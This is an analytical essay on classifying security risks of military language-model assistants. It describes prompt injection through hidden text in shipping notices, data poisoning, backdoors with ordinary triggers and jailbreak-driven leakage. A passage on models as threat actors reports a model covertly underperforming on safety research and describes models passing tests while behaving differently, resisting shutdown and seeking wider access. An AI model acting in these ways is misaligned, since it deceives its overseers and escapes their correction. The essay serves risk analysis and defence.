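If the headquarters fine-tuned its assistant on old reports, an officer who asked for a sample report might get a real source's name, and so might an intruder with a stolen password. If only the officer sees the name, the harm may be limited to a loss of trust in the model, which Yorkman and Reith expect even without an adversary. If the intruder sees it, the source may die. Because the worst harm requires an adversary but some harm does not, a yes-or-no answer to whether the risk remains without one would be incomplete.

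The intruder's request also fits Yorkman and Reith's descriptions of both data leakage and prompt manipulation. It is data leakage because the model discloses something from its training data, and prompt manipulation because that heading covers malicious prompts that produce "harmful or unintended outputs". An organisation that counts incidents by heading could count this one twice.

An adversary who expects a model to hallucinate can exploit the error, although hallucination looks like a safer fit for the vulnerability category and Yorkman and Reith describe it without mentioning adversaries. In the planning cell, the model described a bridge as still passable because of a five-week-old report. An enemy with the same commercial model could test it on similar reports and learn that it tends to fill such gaps with reassuring words. The enemy could then destroy the bridge and conceal its destruction.

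Nobody in this example has typed a malicious prompt or altered the training data, so the attack matches neither of the listed threat-centric risks. A flood could have made the sentence false just as easily, but an enemy can choose to do so the night before a convoy. The example is hypothetical, and the plan would work only if the model reliably made the same mistake. Jensen and colleagues got varying answers from repeated prompts, which suggests that an enemy couldn't count on this.

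Poisoning is harder to place because the attack creates the weakness. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), a paper from the chip maker Intel, points out that adversaries can introduce vulnerabilities through the training data, the training process, or the goals that developers use for validation. A backdoor planted this way would not exist without an adversary, but it stays in the weights even if the adversary loses interest. An innocent user could then set it off, particularly if the trigger is something ordinary such as a company's name in a file path.

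The harm therefore depends on an adversary acting only before training. Afterwards, the headquarters has a flawed system that can do damage whether or not anyone is still trying to hurt it. Yorkman and Reith's wording reflects this, since they warn that corrupted models could "introduce systemic vulnerabilities", which is almost the phrase they use to define the other category.

Prompt injection works because models don't reliably separate instructions from data, and the same flaw can cause harm by accident. Suppose the planning cell's document store contains a memo, written for the press office, telling staff to leave casualty figures out of all summaries. If the retrieval software selects the memo, the model may follow it and omit the figures from the morning page. This accident is purely vulnerability-centric because it involves no adversary and wouldn't happen if the model could separate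 instructions from data. If a foreign intelligence service hides an instruction in a document, the attack exploits the same flaw but fits both categories. Yorkman and Reith list only the malicious version.

### Other meanings of "vulnerability-centric"

RAND's 2026 scheme, by Alhajjar and colleagues, has the same label as one of Yorkman and Reith's categories but covers a different set of risks. It includes poisoned training data and crafted prompts, which Yorkman and Reith would classify as threat-centric.

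The two publications use "vulnerability-centric" differently, but they don't disagree about any fact. Alhajjar and colleagues use it for a method of analysis that they offer as an alternative to lists of attacks, so they describe each attack by the weakness that allows it. Yorkman and Reith use it for a group of risks. The difference could cause trouble in a contract. If a defence ministry ordered a "vulnerability-centric assessment", the contractor might include or omit poisoning and prompt injection depending on which publication it had read.

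Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel say that an AI-based vulnerability occurs when an adversary manipulates an AI system to compromise a product or its users' data, or to steal the model or its training data. A hallucination that no adversary provoked isn't a vulnerability under this definition, though Yorkman and Reith treat it as one of their main examples.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also propose a way to record an attack without choosing between the two headings. They identify eight types of asset, including inputs, outputs, datasets and model parameters. For each asset, an analyst selects from a list of nine capabilities to record what an adversary could do to it. Four capabilities concern reading the asset, from seeing all of it to observing only how often the system uses it. Four concern changing it, and the last is making it unavailable.

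An analyst could describe the forged shipping notice in the planning cell like this:

1. The forger wrote the notice, so they can change it in any way they like.
2. The notice becomes part of the prompt, so the forger can contribute to the model's input. They can't read or rewrite the rest of it.
3. The output depends on the input, so the forger can influence the morning page.

The forger's power shrinks at each step, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues expect when control over one component passes to a larger asset. A defender could also use the record to see where to break the chain. Ordinary software flaws fit into it too, since a coding error might let an attacker reach the prompt. The method handles the overlap between Yorkman and Reith's categories better than their own headings do, but it covers only an adversary's capabilities, so it has no natural place for accidents such as the press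 office's memo.

### Losing access to a model

A model can become unavailable without being attacked or malfunctioning. On 12 June 2026 the US government forced the AI company Anthropic to take its two most powerful models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, off the market (Lee, 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos.

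Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that both models were now subject to export restrictions, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law in Singling Out Anthropic’s Latest Models*. Foreign nationals could no longer use them, and in theory this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government did not order a general shutdown, but Anthropic blocked everyone to be sure of complying. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to De Mooy's (2026) *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*.

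An export order from a friendly government would fit neither category for a headquarters that relied on one of these models. The Commerce Department isn't an adversary in Yorkman and Reith's sense, and the order would have the same effect on a model that never leaked a secret or invented a fact.

The real case is slightly harder to classify because a weakness helped to trigger it. Researchers at Amazon had found a narrow jailbreak that got Fable 5 to provide information about security flaws when they directed it at websites. If that was the government's true reason, removing the weakness might have prevented the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes a different explanation, that the administration was pursuing a long dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models. In that case, the government might have issued the order even if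 the model had been flawless. Either way, users lost the models because of a legal decision, not because someone had used the jailbreak against them.

Allied forces have particular reason to plan for losing access to US models. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) noted that the government had still not published its framework for advanced models, and that it was unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An allied headquarters that had planned around a US model therefore couldn't tell from public rules whether it would keep access to the next version.

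US forces can also lose a tool because of decisions by their own organisations. The Army blocked the AI assistant NIPRGPT from its networks months before the Air Force shut it down. Even when a replacement is ready, a headquarters would have to repeat its tests before relying on it, because the new model will make different errors from the old one.

A broader definition of weakness would bring these cases into the framework. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report from a US think tank, counts dependence on outside suppliers of cloud services, electricity and communications as a vulnerability of military AI. It also counts uncertainty about who would get scarce computing power if military and civilian users both needed it in a crisis. If relying on one supplier is a weakness, removing that reliance prevents much of the harm, because a headquarters that had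 already tested a second model could switch to it. Yorkman and Reith, however, confine the category to weaknesses "within LLMs". They mention models that fail to function in operations, but only as a result of poisoning.

### A model as a threat actor

OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*) that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did less than users asked on safety research without telling them. Researchers had no evidence that this was strategic.

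The Federation of American Scientists sets out how a model could go further and become a threat in its own right. Its report uses a common formula from national security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

The report defines threat as intent multiplied by capability. Under the view of AI it calls "normal technology", people remain the source of the threat and AI makes them more capable. Under the view it calls "autonomous power", an advanced system could itself supply both the intent and the capability.

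Part of the reasoning is that very different goals can call for the same intermediate steps. An agent with the job of keeping a supply database accurate can't do that job while it is switched off, so resisting shutdown would serve the goal although nobody asked for it. Gaining more access to the network might serve it too. The Federation of American Scientists then describes how weaknesses in a system's development and use could produce such an actor:

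1. Training rewards something measurable, such as high ratings from evaluators, that only approximates what the developers want. A capable system may learn to win approval instead of being accurate.
2. Evaluation rewards good behaviour during tests. A system that can recognise a test may learn to pass it while behaving differently elsewhere.
3. Deployment gives the system tools, data and permissions, which let it act on what it has learned.

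At that point the system would resemble a disloyal employee with valid credentials. It could exploit the organisation's other weaknesses and might create new ones, for example by planting backdoors.

Yorkman and Reith's definitions don't cover such an actor, because they treat threats as external and the model is inside the organisation. Their closest heading is misalignment, but they describe that as output that departs from the organisation's rules, not as behaviour that adapts to avoid correction. The two-question test doesn't settle how to classify the case either, because the answer depends on whether the model counts as an adversary. If it does, the case belongs in both categories; otherwise, it is an ordinary weakness.

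The choice of category matters when checking whether a problem has been fixed. When a programmer adds a missing permission check to the planning cell's retrieval software, the software doesn't look for another way to release the file. But a model that had learned to hide its behaviour from evaluators might also hide it from the next evaluation, so passing that evaluation would be weaker evidence that the problem had gone.

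The Federation of American Scientists treats its formula, which multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, as a rule of thumb and warns that the factors don't always vary independently. If an organisation halves its vulnerability while the threat and consequence stay the same, the risk falls by half. But if the vulnerability also generates the threat in direct proportion, halving it halves the threat too, and the risk falls to a quarter for the same consequence. Doubling the vulnerability would then quadruple the risk.

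The evidence for this kind of threat is limited. In controlled demonstrations, models have manipulated the conditions of an evaluation or resisted shutdown. Critics reply that many of these experiments used artificial settings and prompts that pushed the model towards a goal, and that they do not show a model is likely to behave this way in ordinary use. The Federation of American Scientists presents both sides without choosing between them, in a report that received funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The danger is smaller for the planning cell in any case, because its assistant only writes text and lacks the tools and permissions that the deployment step requires.

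### Malfunction or attack?

The examples so far have given the cause of each failure, but in a crisis officers may see only that a system has failed. *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a RAND Europe study for the UK Foreign Office published in September, examined what could follow. It analysed five scenarios to illustrate how attacks on AI systems in armed forces or critical national infrastructure might affect strategic stability, meaning how well rival states can avoid a war that neither wants.

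An attack on an AI system can be hard to tell from the normal malfunction of a fragile model. RAND concludes that this ambiguity, together with the difficulty of identifying an attacker, creates opportunities for miscalculation and mistrust. As the tools for attacking AI spread, non-state groups can use them too, which adds to the number of possible suspects. Scenarios can show that such a chain of events is plausible, but not how likely it is.

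A calculation shows why the ambiguity is worse in a crisis. Let *m* be the chance that the planning cell's assistant leaves out something important by accident on a given morning, and let *q* be the chance that an attack makes it do so. When an omission occurs, the probability that an attack caused it is

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*m*)

Suppose accidents happen on 1 per cent of mornings. In quiet times an adversary attacks on one morning in 1,000 and succeeds half the time, so *q* is 0.0005 and the probability that an attack caused the omission is about 5 per cent. In a crisis the officers believe that the adversary is attacking on one morning in ten, so *q* is 0.05 and the probability is about 84 per cent. The omission is the same in both cases, but the officers reach a different conclusion because their belief about the adversary has changed, and that belief may be wrong.

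Repairing weaknesses would make failures easier to interpret. If accidents occurred on only 0.1 per cent of mornings, the probability that a failure in quiet times was caused by an attack would rise from 5 per cent to about one in three, because fewer failures would be accidental. However, officers could only know that the accident rate was that low after extensive testing under realistic conditions.

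Investigators can look for direct evidence of the cause, but some of it is hard to obtain. A hidden instruction in a shipping notice would point to an attack, but failing to find one would not rule an attack out, since the cause might be a backdoor in the model's weights. Running the same request again may not help, because the model might give a different answer. The Federation of American Scientists adds that military systems combine data from satellites, contractors, allies and open sources, so it is hard to trace an error to its source.

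According to one report, staff may mistake a system failure for hostile action, or dismiss real signs of hostile action because they conflict with the model's output. Its historical example is the Soviet early-warning system Oko, which wrongly indicated a missile attack in 1983. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, disregarded the warning. Petrov only had to judge whether missiles were coming. With AI, officers might have to judge at the same time whether someone had tampered with the system, and the suspicion of tampering can itself do damage. RAND similarly finds that the mere perception of vulnerability to attack can weaken the credibility of UK defence among allies and adversaries.

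SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that military AI can shorten the time for decisions even when it has no connection to nuclear weapons, and that opaque recommendations can bias a decision-maker towards acting. RAND identifies another danger where conventional and nuclear forces share command and communications systems. An attacker aiming at the conventional side could hit the nuclear side by accident, and the victim would have to guess which one the attacker had meant to hit.

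Some responses to a failure don't depend on its cause. Officers can stop using a suspect assistant and read the reports themselves before anyone knows why it failed. RAND recommends recovery plans and fallback options, which would help after either a malfunction or an attack. It also recommends reviews after serious incidents, when investigators have more time. Other decisions depend on the cause, above all whether to accuse or retaliate against another state. For these, RAND recommends sharing information with allies about incidents and attackers, and setting up communication channels with adversaries in advance.

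Safety engineering offers a way to judge a system without first deciding who is at fault. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) use "safety" to mean preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in a hazardous way, which can include harm to military assets. They argue that military AI should meet a risk threshold, a level of risk above which someone has to act. In their view, weak systems expose armed forces both to the systems' own mistakes and to adversaries who exploit them. But a threshold is harder to apply to attacks than to accidents, because engineers can estimate an accident rate from past performance, while an enemy may leave a system alone for years and then attack it at a critical moment.

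### Two viewpoints on one risk

A defender of Yorkman and Reith could reply that the overlaps are harmless because the categories are two views of the same risk and were never meant to be mutually exclusive. Prompt injection would then appear under both, just as NIST's method lets analysts reach one risk from different starting points.

Some of the 2025 paper's wording supports this. Yorkman and Reith call the threat-centric and vulnerability-centric approaches "perspectives", and they say that established practice emphasises the "interplay" between fixing internal weaknesses and countering external threats. They never say a risk can belong to only one category. Their countermeasures overlap too. They recommend red teaming against both bias and prompt manipulation, and fine-tuning against both misinformation and prompt manipulation. They also say, in a single sentence, that cleaning the training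 data helps against both leakage and prompt injection.

The paper's structure suggests that its two categories are groups of risks rather than viewpoints. According to the abstract, the survey "categorizes these challenges", and the introduction refers to a "categorization" and a "classification". Each risk then appears under one heading, in a section devoted to one category. Yorkman and Reith examine no risk from both sides. They do not, for example, discuss data leakage both as a property of the model and as the aim of a spy. The wording still allows the categories to be read as viewpoints, but the paper does not apply them that way. An organisation that preferred this reading would itself have to ask who might exploit each listed weakness and what each listed attack relies on.

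That extra work would deal with most of the risks that fit both categories, including the enemy who plans around a hallucination and the press office's memo that the model treats as an order. It would help much less with risks that fit neither. An analyst who checked the planning cell's assistant for flaws and then for attacks would still have no reason to ask what happens if the supplier switches it off.

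## What the classification helps with

Yorkman and Reith hope their survey will be a reference for policymakers, researchers and practitioners, but they don't say which decisions the two categories should inform. The categories could plausibly help with choosing safeguards, assigning work, choosing tests and sharing information. US defence organisations already do all four, so their procedures are a fair way to check whether separating weaknesses from attacks helps.

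### Choosing safeguards

A classification helps with choosing safeguards if knowing a risk's category narrows the options. Yorkman and Reith usually recommend several safeguards for a risk without ranking them, so picking the main one takes some judgement. The last column of the table lists any risk in the other category for which they recommend the same safeguard or a closely related one.

| Risk | Category | Main safeguard | Also recommended against |
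|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | Vulnerability-centric | Access controls on sensitive data | Data poisoning |
| Bias | Vulnerability-centric | Balanced training data | – |
| Hallucination | Vulnerability-centric | Retrieval of verified documents | – |
| Departure from policy | Vulnerability-centric | Fine-tuning on approved military material | Prompt manipulation |
| Prompt manipulation | Threat-centric | Monitoring of outputs | Data leakage |
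| Data poisoning | Threat-centric | Screening of training data | Data leakage |

Four of the six safeguards serve both categories, so the category does little to narrow the choice. It matters more for how a safeguard is set up. For example, engineers screen training data for secrets and for poisoned data at the same point in training, but the first check needs a filter for names and locations and the second needs one for suspicious passages.

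Retrieval reduces hallucination but also exposes the model to indirect prompt injection. A headquarters that dealt with weaknesses first and attacks later could therefore give an attacker a new way in by installing retrieval to fix a weakness.

The category also doesn't determine how much protection to buy. *The Calculus of Caution* (Swanson, 2024) describes a framework that the US Army was then building, in which every AI tool would get basic safeguards and more critical tools would get up to two further layers. Swanson compares excessive protection to putting a bank vault's lock on a child's piggy bank, which would be wasteful whatever the type of threat.

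### Sorting by stage, element and attack path

In July 2025 the DoD (2025) issued the second version of its *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, which helps its organisations choose from a standard catalogue of security controls. DoD arranges the threats by stage of a system's life:

- In design and acquisition, the threat is a compromised supply chain, which can affect the hardware, the data, the software or the model itself.
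- In development, the threats are poisoning, unauthorised access, incorrect configuration, and theft of training data to build a substitute model.
- In deployment and use, there are 23 entries, including evasion, injection attacks, denial of service and extraction of the model.

Monitoring has its own tables. DoD also marks whether each control applies to the model or to the infrastructure layer (the hardware, cloud services and software that host the model). During design, for example, provenance checks apply to the model, and a plan for managing supply-chain risk applies to the infrastructure.

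DoD lists weaknesses and attacks together as threats to a deployed model, including bias, drift (a decline in performance as conditions change), data poisoning, flawed software libraries and configuration errors. Its entry on incorrect configuration covers both malicious and accidental changes to data or models. This grouping makes sense for someone choosing controls, because the same control can work against both. For example, one of the listed controls requires two people to approve a change, which works against both a saboteur and a careless engineer.

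MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, sorts risks by the part of the system they affect. In *SAFE-AI*, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) divide a system into four elements: the environment (networks, storage and computing power), the AI platform (the operating system and application software), the AI model, and the data used to train and tune it. They require every risk to be dealt with in at least one element. They match threats to controls separately for each element because the same control often calls for different checks. For the environment, for example, access control concerns who can log in to a server, while for the data it concerns who can edit the training set.

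The division into elements leads to a practical rule about leakage. Processing secret material can't cause a model to leak it later unless the processing changes the model. If it does, as in fine-tuning, Kressel and colleagues advise treating the model itself as sensitive. The rule applies whether or not anyone is trying to steal the material.

Both publications draw on MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE bases it on real attacks and red-team demonstrations, and groups the techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve, from reconnaissance to final damage. An analyst can use these groups to trace an attack path, the sequence of steps that leads to the attacker's goal.

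DoD took many of its threats from ATLAS, but its deployment list doesn't preserve their sequence. It lists finding out what family a model belongs to, training a proxy model, verifying an attack on the proxy and evading the real model as separate entries, though one attacker might do them in that order. A defender who saw them as a sequence could look for the easiest place to interrupt it.

The planning cell's hidden sentence, which tells the assistant to leave reports of mines out of the morning page, can be classified under each arrangement.

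| Way of sorting | Where the hidden sentence belongs | What the headquarters learns |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the system's life | Deployment and use | It must protect the running system, because checks at purchase won't stop the sentence |
| System element | The AI platform, whose software retrieves the sentence, and the AI model, which follows it | Which engineers could change something |
| Attack path | After the attacker has worked out what the headquarters reads, and before the page misleads anyone | Where else it could interrupt the attack |
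| Yorkman and Reith's categories | Threat-centric | Somebody intends harm |

Yorkman and Reith's categories help the headquarters least with this attack, but they are more useful for noticing what the other classifications leave out. DoD's threat lists for design, development and deployment omit hallucination, and DoD leaves expectations about performance to a separate Responsible AI Toolkit. Kressel and colleagues exclude reliability and fairness as not directly related to security, although they note that accidents can have similar consequences to attacks and that a defence should cover them too.

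An organisation that relied on these two publications alone could protect the planning cell's assistant carefully and never measure how often it names a village that does not exist. A heading for weaknesses that need no attacker would prompt someone to measure this. The benefit is real but modest, because one more line on a checklist would do the same.

### Assigning work

The best argument for separating deliberate attacks from unintentional failures comes from Eticas, a company that audits AI systems. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) puts them in separate categories because "threat modeling and quality assurance are different disciplines". Someone can be good at one and poor at the other, because quality assurance requires a representative sample of the system's work and a way to recognise a correct answer, while threat modelling requires some idea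 of who would want to interfere, what they could reach and which route would be easiest.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues separate the two disciplines, but they don't argue that different people must do the work. They also don't put everything that isn't an attack under one heading. Their categories only partly match Yorkman and Reith's, because they put leakage under privacy and give bias its own category.

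DoD divides the work by skill and responsibility. Its guide lists seven groups involved in developing a model, including data scientists, privacy officers, cybersecurity teams, lawyers and data owners. Several share responsibility for preventing leakage. Data scientists remove identifying details, data owners decide who gets access, and cybersecurity teams protect the stored data from breaches and poisoning. Assigning weaknesses to one team and attacks to another would split the cybersecurity team's job in two.

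A boundary like the one Eticas draws appears at a higher level, between the security guide and the toolkit that covers performance. The authorising official, who decides whether a system may operate, isn't responsible for the model's performance, but DoD expects that official to take performance figures into account. Somebody has to see both the security and the performance results, because there is a single decision about whether to use the system.

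The two kinds of work also affect each other. Under DoD's procedure, if a scan finds a serious flaw in the infrastructure, administrators fix it and data scientists then retest the model, in case the fix has changed how it behaves. In the planning cell, a filter that removed hidden text from shipping notices might also remove the tables where ports publish mine warnings. A security tester would see that the filter had stopped the attack, but only someone checking the quality of the summaries would notice that the warnings were missing.

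### Choosing tests

Weaknesses and attacks seem to call for different tests. To study a weakness, testers can give the system a large sample of ordinary requests and count the errors. The error rate predicts future errors as long as future requests resemble the sample. Attackers deliberately choose requests unlike those in the sample, which is why testers use red teaming.

If a model reveals a source's name in response to one ordinary request in a million, random testing will almost certainly miss the fault, but an attacker who finds the right wording may be able to get the name every time. Red teaming can show that an attack is possible, but if the team fails, the organisation learns only that this team didn't find a way in the time it had.

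For data leakage, a tester needs both methods. Galdon Clavell and colleagues examined published results for GPT-4-0314, a March 2023 version of GPT-4. Testers had put email addresses into the prompt and checked whether the model disclosed them. It disclosed none in response to a plain request. The disclosure rate rose to 51 per cent when the prompt included one example of a model disclosing such information, and to 84 per cent with three examples.

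Two of these three error rates measure the effect of an attack. A headquarters that treated leakage purely as a weakness, and tested it with ordinary requests, would have recorded a rate of zero. The average of the three rates, 45 per cent, would be no better, because it describes none of the conditions. Eticas therefore grades a system on its worst result. The model is old and the test covered only email addresses, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, but testing under only one condition is still a problem.

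Eticas also splits a risk if assessing it takes two different methods, and merges two risks if testers would always assess them together. For leakage, it sets different limits for different routes. A model gets the worst grade if it reproduces personal data from its training in 30 per cent of trials, but the limit is 60 per cent for data that a user typed into the prompt, because that user has at least some idea of the exposure. Yorkman and Reith's categories are too broad to guide a tester at this level of detail.

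Two programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set out to measure different things. The older one, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), has ended. DARPA announced it in 2019, when most research on attacking AI concerned image recognition. GARD aimed to develop a theory of what makes a model defensible, create defences that would work against broad classes of attack, and build a testbed for comparing those defences. Its researchers released a software testbed called Armory, which runs attacks against defended models and records how well the models perform. GARD therefore mainly measured performance under attack, usually in a laboratory.

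DARPA's current programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), concerns whole systems in conditions closer to combat. DARPA considers the operational security risks of battlefield AI "largely unknown" because researchers have usually tested attacks in well-controlled settings and have not demonstrated them in operations. The programme's solicitation, *HR001125S0009 SABER*, called for a red team that could assess the operational impact of AI-specific vulnerabilities.

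The planned tests involve an off-road vehicle with colour cameras and lidar (laser distance measurement), and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team has to consider effects on several sensors, so fooling one camera may not be enough. DARPA will also vary how much the team knows about the system, to find out how much difference an attacker's access makes. Hacking specialists can take part without expertise in physical attacks, because DARPA will combine the contractors into one team.

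SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in a DARPA article that people know how to attack AI systems and know that AI has weaknesses of its own. He thinks they haven't fully explored how an adversary could combine attacks with those weaknesses to do real harm on the battlefield. A test of that combination belongs in both of Yorkman and Reith's categories.

SABER covers air and ground systems that could enter service within one to three years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*. In February 2026 DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract to develop tools and techniques for the programme, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Because SABER tests vehicles and drones, its results won't directly show how well an assistant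 that summarises documents would resist attacks.

### Sharing information

If the planning cell discovers the hidden sentence in the shipping notice, it has two findings to report. The first is that this version of the model follows instructions in text that people can't see. The model's supplier and everyone else who runs the model need to know that, but most of them don't need to know who wrote the sentence. The second is that a foreign intelligence service is planting such text in shipping notices. That matters to other headquarters that read the same notices, even if they use a different model, but it may be secret because it reveals how the cell identified the author.

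Separating weaknesses from attacks is more useful for reporting than for choosing safeguards, because reports of weaknesses and reports of attacks have different readers and may need different levels of secrecy. Part of this reporting system already exists for ordinary software. US Cyber Command issues vulnerability alerts, and DoD expects the owners of AI systems to apply the relevant patches. Many weaknesses in language models have no patch, so an alert about a language model would often have to recommend restricting its use instead.

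Public sources on AI security follow a similar division, though not neatly. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) reviewed these sources for the telecoms company Orange in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. They distinguish catalogues of vulnerabilities from sources about adversaries, and their leading example of the latter is ATLAS. Sources about adversaries support threat intelligence, the collection and sharing of information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave.

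Their main example of a vulnerability catalogue is the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by volunteers. One of its reports covers a model that rates the mood of a text. The model showed bias by rating the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. No attacker is involved, so the report would fit Yorkman and Reith's vulnerability category. But AVID's classification also includes data poisoning and adversarial examples, which they would call threats. Krawczyk and colleagues counted only 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on AVID's public site, too few for a defence organisation to rely on it for coverage.

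Krawczyk and colleagues also describe a third kind of source, which records incidents. By March 2026, the AI Incident Database listed 1,366 distinct incidents, including a fatal crash involving an autonomous car and a wrongful arrest after a face-recognition error. An incident record is useful even before anyone knows whether an attack or a malfunction caused the incident, but a system with only two channels would have no channel for it.

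Contributors to the same database almost always fill in the basic facts, such as the date, the system and who was harmed. They can also classify the incident by type of harm, cause or the attacker's intent, but these fields are optional and are empty in most reports. A defence ministry that wanted reports sorted into weaknesses and attacks would probably have to assign someone to sort them after they are submitted.

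### What US law requires

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the annual US defence policy law, took effect on 18 December 2025. It requires an AI security framework, but Congress did not organise that framework around Yorkman and Reith's two categories.

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the U.S. Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI systems that the department acquires. It must cover:

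- risks to and from the workforce, including insiders
- training in AI security
- supply-chain risks, including counterfeit parts and data poisoning
- deliberate tampering
- unintended exposure or theft of systems and data
- security management, including continuous monitoring and incident reporting
- an evaluation of commercial monitoring tools

The level of security must be proportional to the harm to national security or foreign policy that would result if someone stole or tampered with the technology. Contractors must follow the resulting rules, and the most capable systems get priority. Congress also told the department to build on existing frameworks, including NIST's publications, and to weigh the benefits of security against how much it would slow AI development. Congress set no deadline for the framework but required a progress update within 180 days.

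In a companion provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the U.S. Congress gave the department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to develop and implement a cybersecurity policy for AI. The policy must protect against "security threats" that include prompt injection, jailbreaks, model theft and data leakage. Yorkman and Reith treat leakage as a weakness, so an organisation using their headings would have to reclassify it as a threat when reporting on compliance.

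Neither section names hallucination or bias. The same act separately requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. If the department neglected that assessment, it could therefore comply with the security provisions and still know little about how often its models are wrong.

As of mid-November 2026, Congress had yet to negotiate and pass a final NDAA for fiscal 2027, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The version the House passed in July would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes the programme's task as finding, tracking, analysing and fixing "AI-related issues" from development to operation. That wording is broad enough to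 cover an invented village, a hidden instruction or a failure with no known cause. The Senate committee's bill would standardise how the department manages cybersecurity risk across the armed services, as MeriTalk reported in *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

### Evidence that sorting improves security

Yorkman and Reith, DoD's guide, the Eticas taxonomy and *SAFE-AI* report no study that measured whether sorting risks into weaknesses and attacks makes an organisation more secure. The case for the two categories rests on argument and on their resemblance to existing practice. The same is true of sorting by life stage or system element, although those arrangements at least lead directly to controls that someone can install. Galdon Clavell and colleagues count at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk and find that almost all list risks without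 showing how to test a real system for them.

Congress has asked for some of the missing evidence. The framework under Section 1513 must include measures of progress and effectiveness, and Section 1512 required a review of how well the department's AI security practices work, with a report due by 31 August 2026. The review could show whether the practices work as a whole, but it is unlikely to isolate the effect of a classification, because organisations that sort their risks carefully are probably careful in other ways too.

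A small experiment could isolate the effect of the classification. Researchers could plant the same flaws in several copies of a planning assistant and give each copy to a different team of assessors. Some teams would use Yorkman and Reith's two headings, some would use DoD's life stages, and some would use no classification. The researchers would then compare how many flaws each team found and how long it took. A few of the flaws should fit neither heading, such as a contract that lets the supplier withdraw the model at a day's notice, because a team that has filled in both headings may think it has finished.

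## Mission impact and how it is assessed

An organisation that has listed a system's weaknesses and the possible attacks on it still has to decide which to deal with first. For armed forces, that decision should depend largely on mission impact. For a failure *f*, a task *m* and a time *t*, the effect on the task's chance of success is

*I*(*f*, *m*, *t*) = Pr(*m* succeeds without *f* at time *t*) − Pr(*m* succeeds with *f* at time *t*)

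with everything else the same. The effect on the task's cost needs a separate figure, because a task can succeed at a price in lives, fuel or hours that the commander would not have chosen to pay. The formula compares what happens with and without the failure, so it doesn't include the likelihood that the failure occurs.

A sentence hidden in a shipping notice might make the planning cell's assistant omit reports of mines from the morning page. The table separates mission impact from three other quantities that people often confuse with it.

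| Quantity | What it measures | The hidden sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the flaw | How much the flaw lets someone do to the system | High, because any text the model reads could steer its answer |
| Likelihood of attack | The chance that someone plants such a sentence and it works | Depends on the adversary and on the cell's defences |
| Damage to the system | What the organisation has to repair or replace | None, because the assistant runs normally the next day |
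| Mission impact | The fall in the task's chance of success, or the rise in its cost | Possibly large if ships are about to enter the mined water, and none if they are in dock for a month |

A system can also suffer extensive damage while most of the mission continues. Garstka (2019), a DoD official, used the example of the shipping company Maersk, which the NotPetya malware hit in 2017. Maersk had to install 4,000 new servers and 45,000 new PCs, yet its shipping volume fell by only 20 per cent because staff handled the rest by hand. The attack still cost the company $200 million to $300 million in earnings, so the impact was partly lost volume and partly financial. The comparison with military operations is limited, because Maersk's customers helped it to keep going and an army cannot expect such help from its enemy.

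### Why the two lists cannot rank risks by impact

The argument against using Yorkman and Reith's categories to set priorities has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The mission impact of a failure depends on which task the organisation is carrying out, what the task needs from the system at that moment, and what could take the system's place.
2. A list of weaknesses describes the system, and a list of attacks describes what adversaries can do to it. Neither contains the information in premise 1.
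3. Therefore neither list, nor the two together, can rank risks by mission impact.

An air-defence example supports premise 1. Norway keeps fighter jets ready to take off within 15 minutes to identify unknown aircraft. *Towards the operationalization of mission-centric frameworks for cyber security risk management* (Mancini, Endregard and Painchaud, 2025) sets out invented but plausible conditions for this mission to succeed. Radar stations must report an object to the control centre within 10 seconds, and at least 80 per cent of the radars must be working. Under these conditions, a nine-second break in communications would be acceptable, but a one-minute break might let an aircraft through. An engineer who studied only the radio link could measure the length of the break but could not derive the 10-second limit, which comes from the mission.

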